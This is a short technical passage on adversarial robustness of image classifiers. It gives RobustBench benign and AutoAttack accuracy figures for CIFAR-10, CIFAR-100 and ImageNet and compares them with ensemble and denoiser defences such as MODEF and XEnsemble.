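In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum by running a new attack on the network at each training step. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues list the best scores at the time of their paper, as percentages.

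| Dataset | Limit, brightness steps | Extra training data | Benign | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | no | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | yes | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | no | 69.2 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | yes | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet | 4 | no | 78.9 | 59.6 |

Today's best scores are at least as high as these records, since newer entries can only have raised them. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, which removes one common reason for AutoAttack to fail. A better attack could still lower the scores, so they are upper limits on robustness.

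At the same limit on CIFAR-10, "Ensemble everything everywhere" kept 11 per cent accuracy and the best random denoiser ensemble kept 45 per cent. The leading single network kept 71 per cent, and it labelled 93.3 per cent of benign images correctly, three percentage points below MODEF. Neither MODEF nor XEnsemble has a score at this limit from an attack on the complete system.
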